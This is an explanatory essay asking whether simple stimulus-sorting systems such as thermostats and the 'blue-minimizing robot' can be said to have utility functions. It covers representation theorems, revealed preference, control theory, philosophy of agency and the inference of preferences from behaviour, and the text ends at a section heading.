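# Can a system that only sorts stimuli have a utility function without being a unified agent?

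## What is a utility function, and what is a discretising system?

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options that rank higher. Economists use utility functions to describe what people buy and how they insure themselves, while philosophers use them to work out what a rational person ought to prefer. Both usually have one chooser in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), for example, uses "agent" to mean something that can deliberate and act, usually an individual person.

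Many organisms and machines do not fit that picture. A thermostat, or a robot that shoots at whatever its camera registers as blue, sorts what reaches its sensors into two or three kinds and has one response for each kind. Such a system does not obviously deliberate, and it may have no single part that could be called a chooser. People still say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. Whether a utility function can describe that want depends on what a utility function is, and the term means less than the word "utility" suggests.

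### From preferences to numbers

A utility function is built from a preference relation, which is a set of facts about whether one option ranks above another or level with it. A ≼ B means that B ranks at least as high as A. If A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, B ranks strictly higher; if both hold, the two tie. The relation is complete if, for any two options A and B, at least one of A ≼ B and B ≼ A holds. It is transitive if A ≼ B and B ≼ C together imply A ≼ C.

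Suppose a traveller choosing a holiday destination prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. We can give each city a number by counting how many of the three cities rank no higher than it does, including itself. Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3, and comparing these numbers recovers all three preferences. If the traveller had ranked Bangkok and Cardiff equally, both would get 3 and Amsterdam would still get 1. The same method works for any finite set of options, provided the preference relation is complete and transitive. A representation theorem is a proof that a utility function can describe any preferences that meet certain axioms, and this result is the simplest one.

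A utility function cannot represent intransitive preferences. Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. A utility function u would need u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A), which is impossible because no number is smaller than itself. It also cannot represent preferences that leave some pair of options uncompared, since any two numbers can be compared.

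The best-known argument for expecting preferences to be transitive is the money pump. Our circular traveller holds a ticket to Amsterdam, swaps it for Bangkok, swaps that for Cardiff, and then pays a small sum to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. The traveller is back at the start with less money. The argument is persuasive when one person holds all three preferences and pays from a single pool of money, but if three separate mechanisms produced the three swaps, it would be less clear who had lost anything.

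Choosers that attend to one feature at a time pose a different challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three cars, where speed stands out when comparing the first with the second, safety when comparing the second with the third, and beauty when comparing the first with the third. These comparisons may not produce an ordering. The philosopher John Broome answers that the worth of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with, and that if the comparison changes how the option appears, that change belongs in its description. This is a reasonable answer for people, but one can redescribe options in this way to accommodate almost any awkward pattern of choice, which is a reason for some caution later in this report.

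### Order and distance

The traveller's numbers 1, 2 and 3 show only an order, so 0, 7 and 1,000 would do equally well. A utility function of this kind is ordinal, and arithmetic on its values is meaningless. For example, suppose one fair coin toss decides between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another decides between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble averages 3 and the second 2.5, so the first looks better. But relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order and raises the second average to 5, which makes the second gamble look better.

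A cardinal utility function also measures how far apart the options are, using the traveller's choices involving lotteries. Suppose Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and the traveller is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The end points are still arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, and each value on the new scale is four times the old one plus one. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Since each traveller's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, nobody can compare one traveller's 3/4 with another's, or add the two, without some further assumption. The same is true of two parts of one organism if each has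 its own scale.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Averaging over a lottery's prizes assumed that people value lotteries by expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with conditions on preferences alone. There are four:

- Completeness: any two lotteries compare.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
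- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C ties with B.
- Independence: if B ranks at least as high as A, it still does when one mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third thing.

Continuity can seem wrong in extreme cases. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for $10, yet the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence faces a stronger challenge. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries like these. In the first pair, one option is $2,400 for certain, and the other is a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second pair, one option is a 34% chance of $2,400, and the other is a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain money in the first pair and the $2,500 gamble in the second. The first choice requires 0.34u(2400)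 to be greater than 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function over the sums of money satisfies both, so the axioms rule out this common pattern of choices.

By the theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that one lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

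That statement does not specify how the preferences come about. The proof builds a function from a list of comparisons, and it does not require that anything compute, store or consult that function. Two systems with entirely different internal workings will get the same u if their comparisons agree. The proof also does not show that only one thing is making the comparisons, because it starts from a single relation without specifying what produced it.

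Economists have long accepted that a utility function need not describe how choices are actually made. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage's 1948 reply to the complaint that no gambler consults a utility curve. They claimed only that people in a certain class of decisions "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and said the sole test of this hypothesis was whether it predicted those decisions well enough. Savage later remarked that even animals might be said to make decisions under uncertainty all the time, though presumably without formal reasoning.

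Friedman and Savage also gave a second argument, which does not carry over to animals or machines. In 1952 they argued that the axioms are principles people would not deliberately violate, and that this is some reason to think people's behaviour respects them. Starmer objects that the step from accepting a principle to acting on it needs a further premise, perhaps a theory of how the mind chooses, which the as-if approach was meant to avoid. A worm does not accept principles at all, so researchers have to test whether its behaviour is consistent.

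### Reading preferences off choices

Economists infer a ranking from choices using a method called revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a shopper takes an apple when an orange is also on offer, the choice reveals a preference for the apple. If the same shopper takes the orange from the same pair on another day, then either the shopper ranks the two equally, or the ranking has changed, or the choices do not come from a ranking. Longer chains of choices allow stricter tests, such as the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which rules out certain cycles in purchases at different prices.

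Inferring a ranking from choices depends heavily on the assumptions that the observer knows which options were available and that the ranking stays the same while the observations accumulate. Completeness, the requirement that the ranking cover every pair of options, follows almost automatically if preference is defined as what one chooses and one has to choose. If preference is instead a mental judgment, a person may have no view on whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

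### Systems that sort

A discretising system sorts a continuous range of stimuli into a few categories and acts on the category alone. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. The system's category map c assigns each stimulus s to one of k categories, and its action rule r assigns an action to each category, so its response to s is r(c(s)). Two stimuli in the same category produce the same action, however different they are, because the rule's only input is c(s).

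A simple thermostat switch has k = 2. It classes temperatures below 20°C as "cold" and the rest as "warm", and turns the heater on for cold and off for warm. It treats 19.9°C the same as −5°C but differently from 20.1°C. Many real thermostats use two slightly different thresholds to stop the heater flickering, so their response also depends on the switch's last position. Every digital machine discretises somewhere, but the label is useful where k is small and the differences that c discards affect the outcome.

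This description does not rank the two states. "Cold" and "warm" are only labels, and swapping them would not change what the switch does. By contrast, in the model of choice in *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory*, a person with complete knowledge ranks some foods, finds that bread is unavailable, and takes the highest-ranked food that remains. If the thermostat's usual response is unavailable because the heater has no power, the switch still closes the same circuit instead of moving to a second choice such as closing the window.

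Revealed preference lets an observer rank only some of the thermostat's options. If the options are simply "on" and "off", the thermostat looks inconsistent, since it chooses "on" at 15 degrees and "off" at 25 with both available each time. Broome's solution is to include the temperature in the option. The thermostat then consistently prefers on-at-15 to off-at-15, and off-at-25 to on-at-25. But it never chooses between on-at-15 and off-at-25, because it does not choose its starting temperature. Revealed preference guarantees completeness only for pairs that actually come up as choices, so an observer who wants a full ranking has to supply the other comparisons.

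### Three things the claim can mean

Suppose somebody now says that the thermostat has a utility function. They might mean any of three things.

In the weakest sense, saying that a system has a utility function is an as-if attribution: the system behaves as though it maximised one, and the speaker makes no claim about its inner workings. For the thermostat, we can assign 1 to heating in the cold and to not heating in the warm, and 0 to the other two combinations. The switch then always takes the option with the higher number. Many other assignments would fit equally well.

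Or they might mean that the system contains a value signal, a quantity that tracks how good the options are and causes the choice between them. This is a claim about mechanism, so examining the inside of the system could show that it is false. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature until it makes or breaks a contact. The bend tracks the temperature and causes the switching, but it does not measure how good "on" is compared with "off", so on this reading the thermostat has no utility function.

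The remaining possibility is an external objective, which is a designer's goal or a quantity favoured by natural selection that explains why the system is built as it is. The engineer wanted a comfortable room at a tolerable cost. That goal may be definite, but it belongs to the engineer rather than the system.

One of these claims can be true of a device while another is false. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, it heats a warm room and leaves a cold one unheated. The as-if function reverses to match the new behaviour, but the external objective stays the same, which is why the householder calls the thermostat faulty. The thermostat has no value signal before or after the mistake.

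The first two claims correspond roughly to an old dispute about people. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. He thinks the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how people choose, but the behaviouristic one is indispensable for advising them. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the behavioural interpretation of preference even for those who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms.

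Accounts differ on which view economists hold. Okasha says they mostly favour the behaviouristic view, while another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they have largely not followed Samuelson's more radical views and treats the psychological reading as dominant. The mentalistic view is too demanding for a thermostat or a worm, since a value signal need not be a judgment or anything else mental. Neither view covers an external objective, which is in neither the system's behaviour nor its mechanism.

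Each of the three claims may require a unified agent, meaning a system in which one ranking governs all choices and a single part or process applies it. An as-if attribution seems to require only consistent behaviour, but behaviour may rarely be consistent unless something keeps it so. A value signal might exist in several copies that conflict. If the objective is external, the unified agent may just be the engineer instead of the system. Which of these claims can be true of a system that consists only of c and r, and do any of them require a unified agent, inside the system or outside it?

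## Why might a utility function presuppose a single agent?

A system that only sorts stimuli into categories and follows a rule for acting on each category has no obvious chooser. Attributing a utility function to it may therefore assume a chooser that isn't part of the system.

A utility function may presuppose a single agent because events count as choices only when an observer treats them as one thing's responses to a set of alternatives. Someone watching a thermostat for a morning, for example, sees only that the circuit closed at nine, opened at twenty past, and closed again at ten. Once these events are treated as choices, the axioms require them to be consistent with each other. The money pump argument gives one person a reason to want that consistency, but it gives no reason to expect it of unconnected mechanisms. A critic can therefore accept that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem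 does not refer to an agent, and still hold that there is reason to expect or demand the consistency it assumes only if there is an agent.

That argument conflates four assumptions. Mathematically, a utility function requires only one of them, that a single ranking covers the system's choices. The other three are that one boundary marks off the system, that one part inside it compares the options, and that one person outside it assigns the numbers.

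### What the mathematics needs

A representation theorem starts with a set of options and a preference relation over them. Neither specifies whose choices to count, so anyone who applies the theorem has to decide where the system's boundary lies. Suppose a house has a heater that runs below 21°C and an air conditioner, with its own thermostat, that runs above 19°C. At 20°C both run. If an observer treats them as two systems, each looks consistent, since the heater pushes the temperature up towards 21°C and the air conditioner pushes it down towards 19°C. But the same behaviour looks inconsistent if the observer treats the house as one system, because it is heating and cooling the same room at once.

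The theorem requires a single ranking, because a utility function describes one preference relation. But one body or machine can have more than one ranking, so the heater and the air conditioner can each have a utility function. The ranking only has to cover the options in the set, so a utility function over room temperatures implies nothing about what else the house does.

A system's choices can follow a ranking that no part of the system holds or applies. Imagine a machine that chooses between A, B and C, two at a time, with a separate switch for each pair. One switch picks B over A, another picks C over B, and the last picks C over A. Utilities of 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C match every choice the machine makes, although each switch handles only two options and has no connection to the others. If we reverse the last switch, the machine's choices form a cycle, like the traveller's.

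It is still natural to expect a single process that compares all the options, because unconnected switches are unlikely to give a consistent order by luck when there are many options. Three two-way switches, one for each pair of three options, have eight possible settings, and six of these give a consistent order. Five options make ten pairs, and if the ten switches were set by coin tosses, the chance of a consistent order would be 120 in 1,024, or about 12%. With ten options it falls to about one in ten million. A single comparing process would explain the consistency, but so would an engineer who set each switch with the others in mind, or natural selection against machines whose choices formed a cycle.

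The theorem implies that a suitable function exists whether or not anyone writes it down. An outside observer matters more when the relation has gaps, as the thermostat's does, because two observers can fill the gaps in opposite ways and both have a utility function that matches everything the thermostat does.

### The robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander makes this critique in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, using the example of a robot about as simple as a thermostat. The robot rolls forward a fixed distance, sweeps a camera, and averages the red, green and blue values of the image's pixels. If the average blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires a laser at the matching part of the scene, and moves on. Its category map has two outputs, and its action rule pairs one of them with firing.

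Anyone watching the robot would call it a blue-minimiser and might guess that its job is, say, to destroy cancer cells marked with blue dye or to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Alexander then adds a side module containing a human-level intelligence, which can observe what the robot does but cannot read its program. He supposes that this intelligence would reach the same conclusion about itself.

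Suppose the robot is in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram five metres in front of itself. The robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, with no effect, every time it enters the room. A machine that was trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. Teaching the side module how holograms work doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because its program still only scans for blue and fires.

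Next, somebody fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does not resist the lens or correct for it afterwards, so it shoots yellow things and leaves blue ones alone. A commenter pointed out that even without the lens, the robot would also fire at white, fuchsia and teal things, because they too have a high blue value.

Alexander argues that the robot is not maximising or minimising anything, and calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its makers may have had a goal of their own, but it was lost when they turned it into code. Someone could still try to attribute a utility function to the robot by writing a longer one, such as minimising whatever its present camera registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding terms to a formula until it passes through every data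 point but predicts new ones less well.

This is a good argument against the utility function that ranks states of the world by how little blue they contain. It is also a good argument against a value signal, since the program has a blue reading and a threshold but nothing that tracks how good firing would be. It does not rule out an as-if attribution, because a function like the thermostat's, with 1 for the programmed response and 0 for the other, fits the robot in front of the hologram, behind the lens and everywhere else. How informative such an easy fit is remains a separate question.

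Two commenters found that this function can rank the responses open to the robot now, but that the robot does nothing to secure more of the higher-ranked ones in future. One proposed that the robot at least prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. The other imagined the robot shooting itself in front of a blue-tinted mirror, which would end its chance to shoot at anything later.

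The robot has no ranking of futures, even though it is fully unified in one respect, since one camera feeds one program, which controls one laser. Alexander imagines the economist Robin Hanson telling the robot that it contains two agents, one opposed to blue and one to yellow, who might agree to take alternate days. Dividing the robot this way would not produce a ranking of futures, because neither half would have one either. A single controller is not enough to give a system a utility function over states of the world, so the robot's lack of such a function is no evidence that disunity was the obstacle.

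The side module does raise a problem about what counts as the robot. One commenter said that if the robot's program replaced their own motor cortex, they would conclude that they had lost control of their body, not that they cared only about blue. On this view the shell holds two systems, and the one with preferences has no access to the laser. Alexander replied that people readily invent reasons for movements they did not choose. His example, for which he cited no study, was patients who explain away an arm movement caused by a surgeon's probe. Whether "the robot" wants to destroy blue things depends partly on which of the two systems the phrase covers.

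### Goals as controlled variables

The most developed reply came from a commenter called Richard, who defended perceptual control theory. According to this psychological theory, associated with William Powers, organisms act to keep their perceptions close to target values. A control system compares a controlled variable with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference, called the error. Richard argued that the robot's controlled variable is the number of blue objects, its reference value is zero, and it fires when the error is positive. The robot's makers also had a goal, but a different one. He thought that describing the mechanism explains the robot's goal, as optics explains rainbows, and does not show that the goal never existed.

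Alexander answered that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects and goes straight from stimulus to response. Richard then turned to the thermostat. On a workbench it is also a stimulus–response device, since an experimenter can set its sensor to any temperature and watch the switch. In a room the experimenter can't do this, because the thermostat controls the sensor's temperature. If the target is 20°C and a nearby candle adds three degrees at the sensor, the heater runs less. The sensor stays at about 20°C while the rest of the room settles at about 17°C, so a person who recorded only candles and room temperatures would conclude that candles cool rooms.

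Let P be the perceived temperature, O the temperature that the heater alone would produce at the sensor, and D the disturbance from the candle, so that P = O + D. If the system holds P at the reference value R, then O must equal R − D. The heating therefore falls as the disturbance rises, and an observer who does not know about R will see only that the heating changes with the disturbance.

We can therefore test whether a system controls a variable by disturbing that variable and seeing whether the system opposes the disturbance. If somebody carries a blue box into the robot's room, the robot destroys it, so it seems to control the number of blue objects. With the lens in place, however, it destroys yellow objects, so what it controls, if anything, is the blue reading. Alexander objected that a robot with that goal would shoot out its own camera and stop. A commenter replied that a system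 need not pursue its goals efficiently. The thermostat supports this reply, since it regulates the temperature without moving its sensor next to a radiator. The hologram is a disturbance that the robot cannot overcome, as an open window in January can be for a thermostat.

Alexander later wrote that he and Richard agreed that the thermostat was a control system and the robot was not. That distinction is hard to maintain. Both devices apply a fixed rule to a reading, and the rule amounts to control only in surroundings where heaters warm rooms and lasers destroy things. Richard had already made this point about the robot.

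A controlled variable is still not a utility function. The thermostat's setting picks out a best temperature, but it does not determine whether 17 degrees is better or worse than 24. The switch's behavior is consistent with u(T) = −|T − 20|, which falls equally fast on both sides of the 20-degree target, and also with a function that falls twice as fast above 20.

Control theory also gives little support to the idea that goals need a single agent. Each control loop has its own reference value, so an organism with many loops has many goals. Perceptual control theory arranges a person's loops in a hierarchy of fewer than a dozen levels, where higher loops set the reference values of lower ones. One commenter explained that if two loops on the same level conflict, the theory predicts that the organism will swing between them. The evidence for this theory is disputed, though the point about the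 thermostat does not depend on it. Alexander had found examples only from simple motor tasks, and another commenter called a paper supporting the theory a mathematical sham.

### Acting on predicted effects

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, thought the robot fell short because it has no model of the world to predict the results of its actions. It therefore does not steer towards any particular result when circumstances change. By this standard, a system pursues a goal only if its decisions depend on their predicted effects. The robot doesn't meet this standard because its program doesn't represent what happens after a shot. Neither does the thermostat, which closes the circuit whether or not the heater works.

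Wei Dai, another contributor, described a robot that passes this test but behaves just as Alexander's robot does. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, and its utility function counts blue cells as bad. It always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change the cell's colour. When it faces the hologram, it predicts that the next shot will work, fires, and makes the same prediction again. Its utility function produces these choices, but an observer who saw only the shots could not tell which robot had a value signal.

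Dai asked what his robot wants, given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. One commenter answered that it wants to minimise the blue cells in its model, and that this goal probably doesn't match any coherent utility function over the real world.

An observer can tell two machines apart by their behaviour if one of them learns from its failures. Another commenter compared a machine that just shoots at blue with a very stupid machine that minimises blue. If something stayed blue, the first would keep firing at it, whereas the second would give up. Dai's robot would also keep firing, because its predictions never change. The test therefore detects learning about consequences rather than prediction as such.

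A system that chooses by predicted effects needs some process that compares the effects of different actions, but that process need not govern everything the system does. For example, a machine could choose its targets by prediction and steer around obstacles by reflex. The comparison process would then govern only its choice of targets.

### Goals in the observer

Perhaps the goal exists only in the observer's mind. One commenter held that this is true of every system, however complex. Another imagined blue aliens that thrive on laser energy and would obviously see the robot as an automatic baby feeder.

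The aliens and the humans predict the same shots but disagree about their purpose, and the robot's behaviour in an ordinary room can't settle the disagreement. Similarly, "it wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts when the thermostat will turn on the heater, but so does a description of its two-position switch. Observation can still rule out some descriptions. Once the lens is in place, "it destroys blue objects" gives wrong predictions, while "it fires when the camera reads blue" still gives right ones. A commenter who drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett said that ascribing a goal is worthwhile only as far as it predicts behaviour, and that observers should revise the ascription when the predictions fail.

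This view requires an observer outside the system, but not a particular one, since the humans and the aliens can each keep their own utility function for the robot. It also has the awkward consequence that, if all goals exist only in observers, an observer's own goals exist only in whoever is observing that observer, and a person's goals no longer differ in kind from a thermostat's.

### Unity as a commitment

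One participant in the LessWrong debate thought people differ from the robot in that they care what they really want. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane makes a similar concern central to being an agent at all. She argues that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within one point of view.

Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, sets out what this unity requires. An agent ought to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what its attitudes imply, and put its options and values in a transitive order. It does so by asking what would be best, all things considered, meaning in light of all its own commitments. Rovane, for example, has sometimes wished she wanted to attend political rallies. But she dislikes crowds and thinks rallies are only one of many worthwhile kinds of political activity, so she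 concludes from her commitments taken together that she ought not to go.

Rovane distinguishes a commitment from a disposition to behave in some way. People can have a commitment that they often fail to live up to, as long as they treat the failures as grounds for self-criticism. A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, could reply that a readiness to criticise oneself is just another disposition. Rovane rejects this reduction because she thinks dispositions concern what an agent is caused to do, whereas commitments set a standard for what it ought to do. If the functionalist is right, an elaborate enough machine could qualify as an agent through its dispositions alone.

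Rovane's account gives the critic some support. She treats transitivity as a requirement on a single point of view, and no such requirement holds between unconnected switches. But a person who is committed to a transitive ordering and never reaches it is one agent without a utility function. The machine with a switch for each pair can have a utility function without being an agent in her sense, since its choices can be transitive even though it isn't committed to anything. On her view, an inconsistency counts as a failing only in a unified agent.

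Rovane's agent also need not coincide with a human body, because its boundary depends on a commitment to rational unity. People achieve this unity through effort, and Rovane thinks they can achieve it within a group, across a whole life, or separately within parts of one life. Members of a group agent usually become less unified themselves, since some of what each of them thinks and intends now belongs to the group's point of view. She claims only that such agents are possible, so her argument does not depend on any group agent having existed. *Why do individuals matter?* (Rovane, 2006) gives Jekyll and Hyde as the most famous fictional case of several persons in one human being.

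Rovane's theory is about persons, who she says have full reflective rationality (Rovane 2004, *Rationality and persons*). Her 2006 essay sets aside "rational automata" as a contested case. Worms and thermostats have never accepted this standard of rationality, so they don't fall short of it.

### Islands of rationality

Many animals seem to fall between the thermostat and the reflective person. Susan Hurley argued in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting in one context that they cannot carry over to others. In *Making sense of animals*, she sets two conditions for such reasons to be the animal's own. The animal must be able to use different means to the same end and the same means to different ends, and it must be able to make mistakes.

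Experimenters can test for the first condition with an omission schedule, in which responding prevents the reward. Rats keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even when this makes them lose the food. But they press a lever less once pressing no longer produces food. Hurley reports that the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson count the lever pressing as intentional action, but not the approach. The hologram is a similar test for the robot, which keeps firing even though firing no longer removes any blue.

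When experimenters make sugar unpleasant by associating it with nausea, rats immediately approach it less, but they keep pressing the lever for it until they encounter it again. Before that happens, no single ranking of sugar fits both behaviours, since the approach behaviour implies a low ranking and the lever pressing a high one. Hurley says that the two kinds of behaviour appear to draw on different stores of knowledge.

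The thermostat is ruled out because it cannot make mistakes. It has some flexibility, because it can reach one target through different outputs. But if it holds a room at 25 degrees, nothing in its dispositions makes this a failed attempt at 20 rather than a successful attempt at 25. Hurley thinks that a system can make mistakes only if it has some internal complexity and is subject to outside constraints, such as the functions that evolution gives to parts of an animal. She concedes that she has no conclusive argument that these conditions are enough, and adds that philosophers have the same difficulty in saying what makes a human's mistake a mistake.

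Her most striking example is Sheba, a chimpanzee studied by Sarah Boysen. Sheba could point to either of two dishes of candies. The candies in the dish she pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba received those in the other dish. She kept pointing to the larger amount, much more often than chance would predict, so she usually got the smaller one. Boysen then replaced the candies with numerals from 1 to 4, which Sheba had already learned. Without further training, Sheba began to choose the smaller numeral and so received more candies. When Boysen put candies back in the dishes, Sheba went back to pointing at the larger amount.

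If Sheba's options are amounts of candy received, she seems to prefer less on some trials and more on others, so no utility function over amounts fits her choices. A utility function does fit if each option also includes how the experimenter displayed the amount, which is John Broome's method of redescribing options. Alternatively, Sheba may have always ranked more candies above fewer but been able to act on that ranking only with numerals, because she could not stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile.

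In a later experiment, Boysen's group had chimpanzees choose between a dish of candies and a numeral. Hurley argues that candies should be especially hard to resist beside a numeral, so if the problem is poor self-control, chimpanzees should do worse on these mixed pairs than on pairs of numerals. Three chimpanzees did equally well on both, which counts against that explanation, and two performed at chance. Five animals are too few to settle the question, and Hurley says her argument does not depend on the answer.

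Transitivity might hold in one domain and fail in another. Hurley describes a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, and infers that A dominates C, but cannot make the same inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. She offers this only as a possibility, and it concerns the monkey's inferences, not its preferences. If preferences were patchy in the same way, an observer could fit a utility function to the monkey's social choices but not to its foraging. The function would meet the theorem's requirement of a single ranking, which applies only to the options in the set, but the observer couldn't use it to work out how much fruit was worth a rise in rank.

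Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with Hurley that animals need not be either intentional agents or habit machines, but doubts that the everyday language of intentions is the right way to describe the cases in between. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that animals are likely to be self-conscious if they reason about means and ends in ways that involve individual innovation. But self-consciousness would not guarantee a single ranking. A rat could be aware of itself as one animal and still press a lever for sugar that it no longer approaches.

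## If any behaviour fits some utility function, what does attributing one say?

A utility function that assigns 1 to the programmed response and 0 to any other fits the thermostat, the robot that shoots at blue, and every other device with a fixed rule. If some function always fits, we learn nothing about a system by saying that it has a utility function. The claim is informative only if it excludes some behaviour, so anyone who makes it has to restrict which functions count or measure how well a function predicts the system's behaviour.

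### Two functions that fit everything

The easiest utility function to attribute is a constant. If every outcome is worth 5, no action is better than any other, so whatever the system does maximises utility. A constant function therefore fits a thermostat, the same thermostat with its wires reversed, and a stone.

The other function, described above, is R(s, a) = 1 when a = π(s) and 0 otherwise, where π(s) is the action the system takes in state s. We can call it the copying function, because it copies the system's behaviour into a table of utilities. Unlike the constant function, it singles out that behaviour, since any departure from π scores less. But an observer has to know what the system does in a state before filling in that state's entry, so the function can't predict anything the observer didn't already know.

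Random behaviour is a partial exception. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal exactly when it is deterministic. If tossing a coin to choose between two actions is optimal, each action must be optimal too, so a machine that always took the first would do just as well. The constant function still fits the coin-tosser, but no utility function makes coin-tossing uniquely optimal.

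The machine with a separate switch for each pair of options is a counterexample only if the utility function must be defined over A, B and C alone. No such function fits the machine's choices when they form a cycle. If the function may also depend on which pair was on offer, "A when the alternative was C" counts as a different option from "A when the alternative was B", and the copying function fits the cycle as well as it fits any other behaviour.

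With that freedom, every setting of the switches has a utility function. If the function may depend only on the item chosen, a setting has one only if it gives a consistent order, and with ten options hardly any settings do. Attributing a utility function over the items alone to a ten-option machine is therefore a strong claim. Its strength comes from the list of things the function may not depend on. John Broome's method of redescribing options shortens that list, so each use of it weakens the claim.

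### What simplicity can and cannot rule out

An observer might reject the copying function because it looks contrived, and keep only the simplest function that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this will not reveal what a system wants unless the observer also knows how competently the system pursues it.

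Armstrong and Mindermann split a behaviour π into a reward function R, which represents what the system wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, so that p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore R and output π. Watching the system for longer would not identify R, since the result holds even if the observer already knows what the system would do in every state.

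A thermostat could therefore be a competent device that prefers 20 degrees. It could equally be a device that prefers any temperature but 20 and always takes the action that serves this preference worst, or a device with no preference that just follows its rule. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function turns the first description into the second, so neither of those two is noticeably simpler than the other.

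They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward function is enough to reconstruct π, so no pair that yields π can be much simpler than π itself. The copying function needs only π, and the planner paired with it, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, needs only a few lines of code. A reward of zero with a planner that always outputs π is just as simple. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that yields π can be.

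A sensible account of a real person probably takes a longer program to write down. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what those people wanted and how they went wrong would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part informally and call the conclusion a conjecture. The whole result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible account. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem.

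People still agree fairly often about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. Given such an assumption, simplicity can be used just to penalise functions made to fit one system.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses it this way. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy as many preferences as possible, so they need to know which things in the world have preferences. Oesterheld starts from a world whose description does not mention agents at all. It is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each have one of a few states, with a rule that determines the next state of the whole collection from the present one. A structure is a pattern of states on some finite set of cells.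 The probability that the structure str, existing at time i, has utility function u follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

The first term on the right is the chance that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure there. P(u) is the prior plausibility of u, and one natural choice is to make it smaller for functions that take longer to describe.

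A small example shows how the prior and the likelihood balance. Nine cells with two states each can form 512 patterns. If the chooser's utility function is constant, every pattern is equally likely, so the actual one has a likelihood of 1/512. A function that only the actual pattern satisfies raises the likelihood to nearly 1. But specifying that pattern takes about nine extra bits, and if each extra bit halves the prior, this function's prior is 512 times lower, which makes it about as probable overall as the constant one. A goal that only this pattern satisfies but that takes just three extra bits to state would be 64 times as probable as either.

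The likelihood also falls when many structures serve a goal equally well. Entropy, a measure of disorder, increases in almost any environment, whatever objects are in it. Someone who wanted more entropy would therefore have no more reason to choose one object than countless others, so the presence of an object that increases entropy is poor evidence of that goal.

Oesterheld expects the constant function to be the most probable utility function for a meaningless structure, so saying that a thing has a constant utility function becomes a way to say that it has no preferences. He treats "u is this structure's goal" as equivalent to "maximising u was the goal of whoever chose this structure", while granting that no such intentions exist in a purely physical world. The utility function he attributes is therefore an external objective with an imaginary designer. He also has to assume that the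 designer was roughly rational, the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found unavoidable. The priors are subjective, and he does not claim that anyone could apply the formula yet.

### Predicting better with a goal than without one

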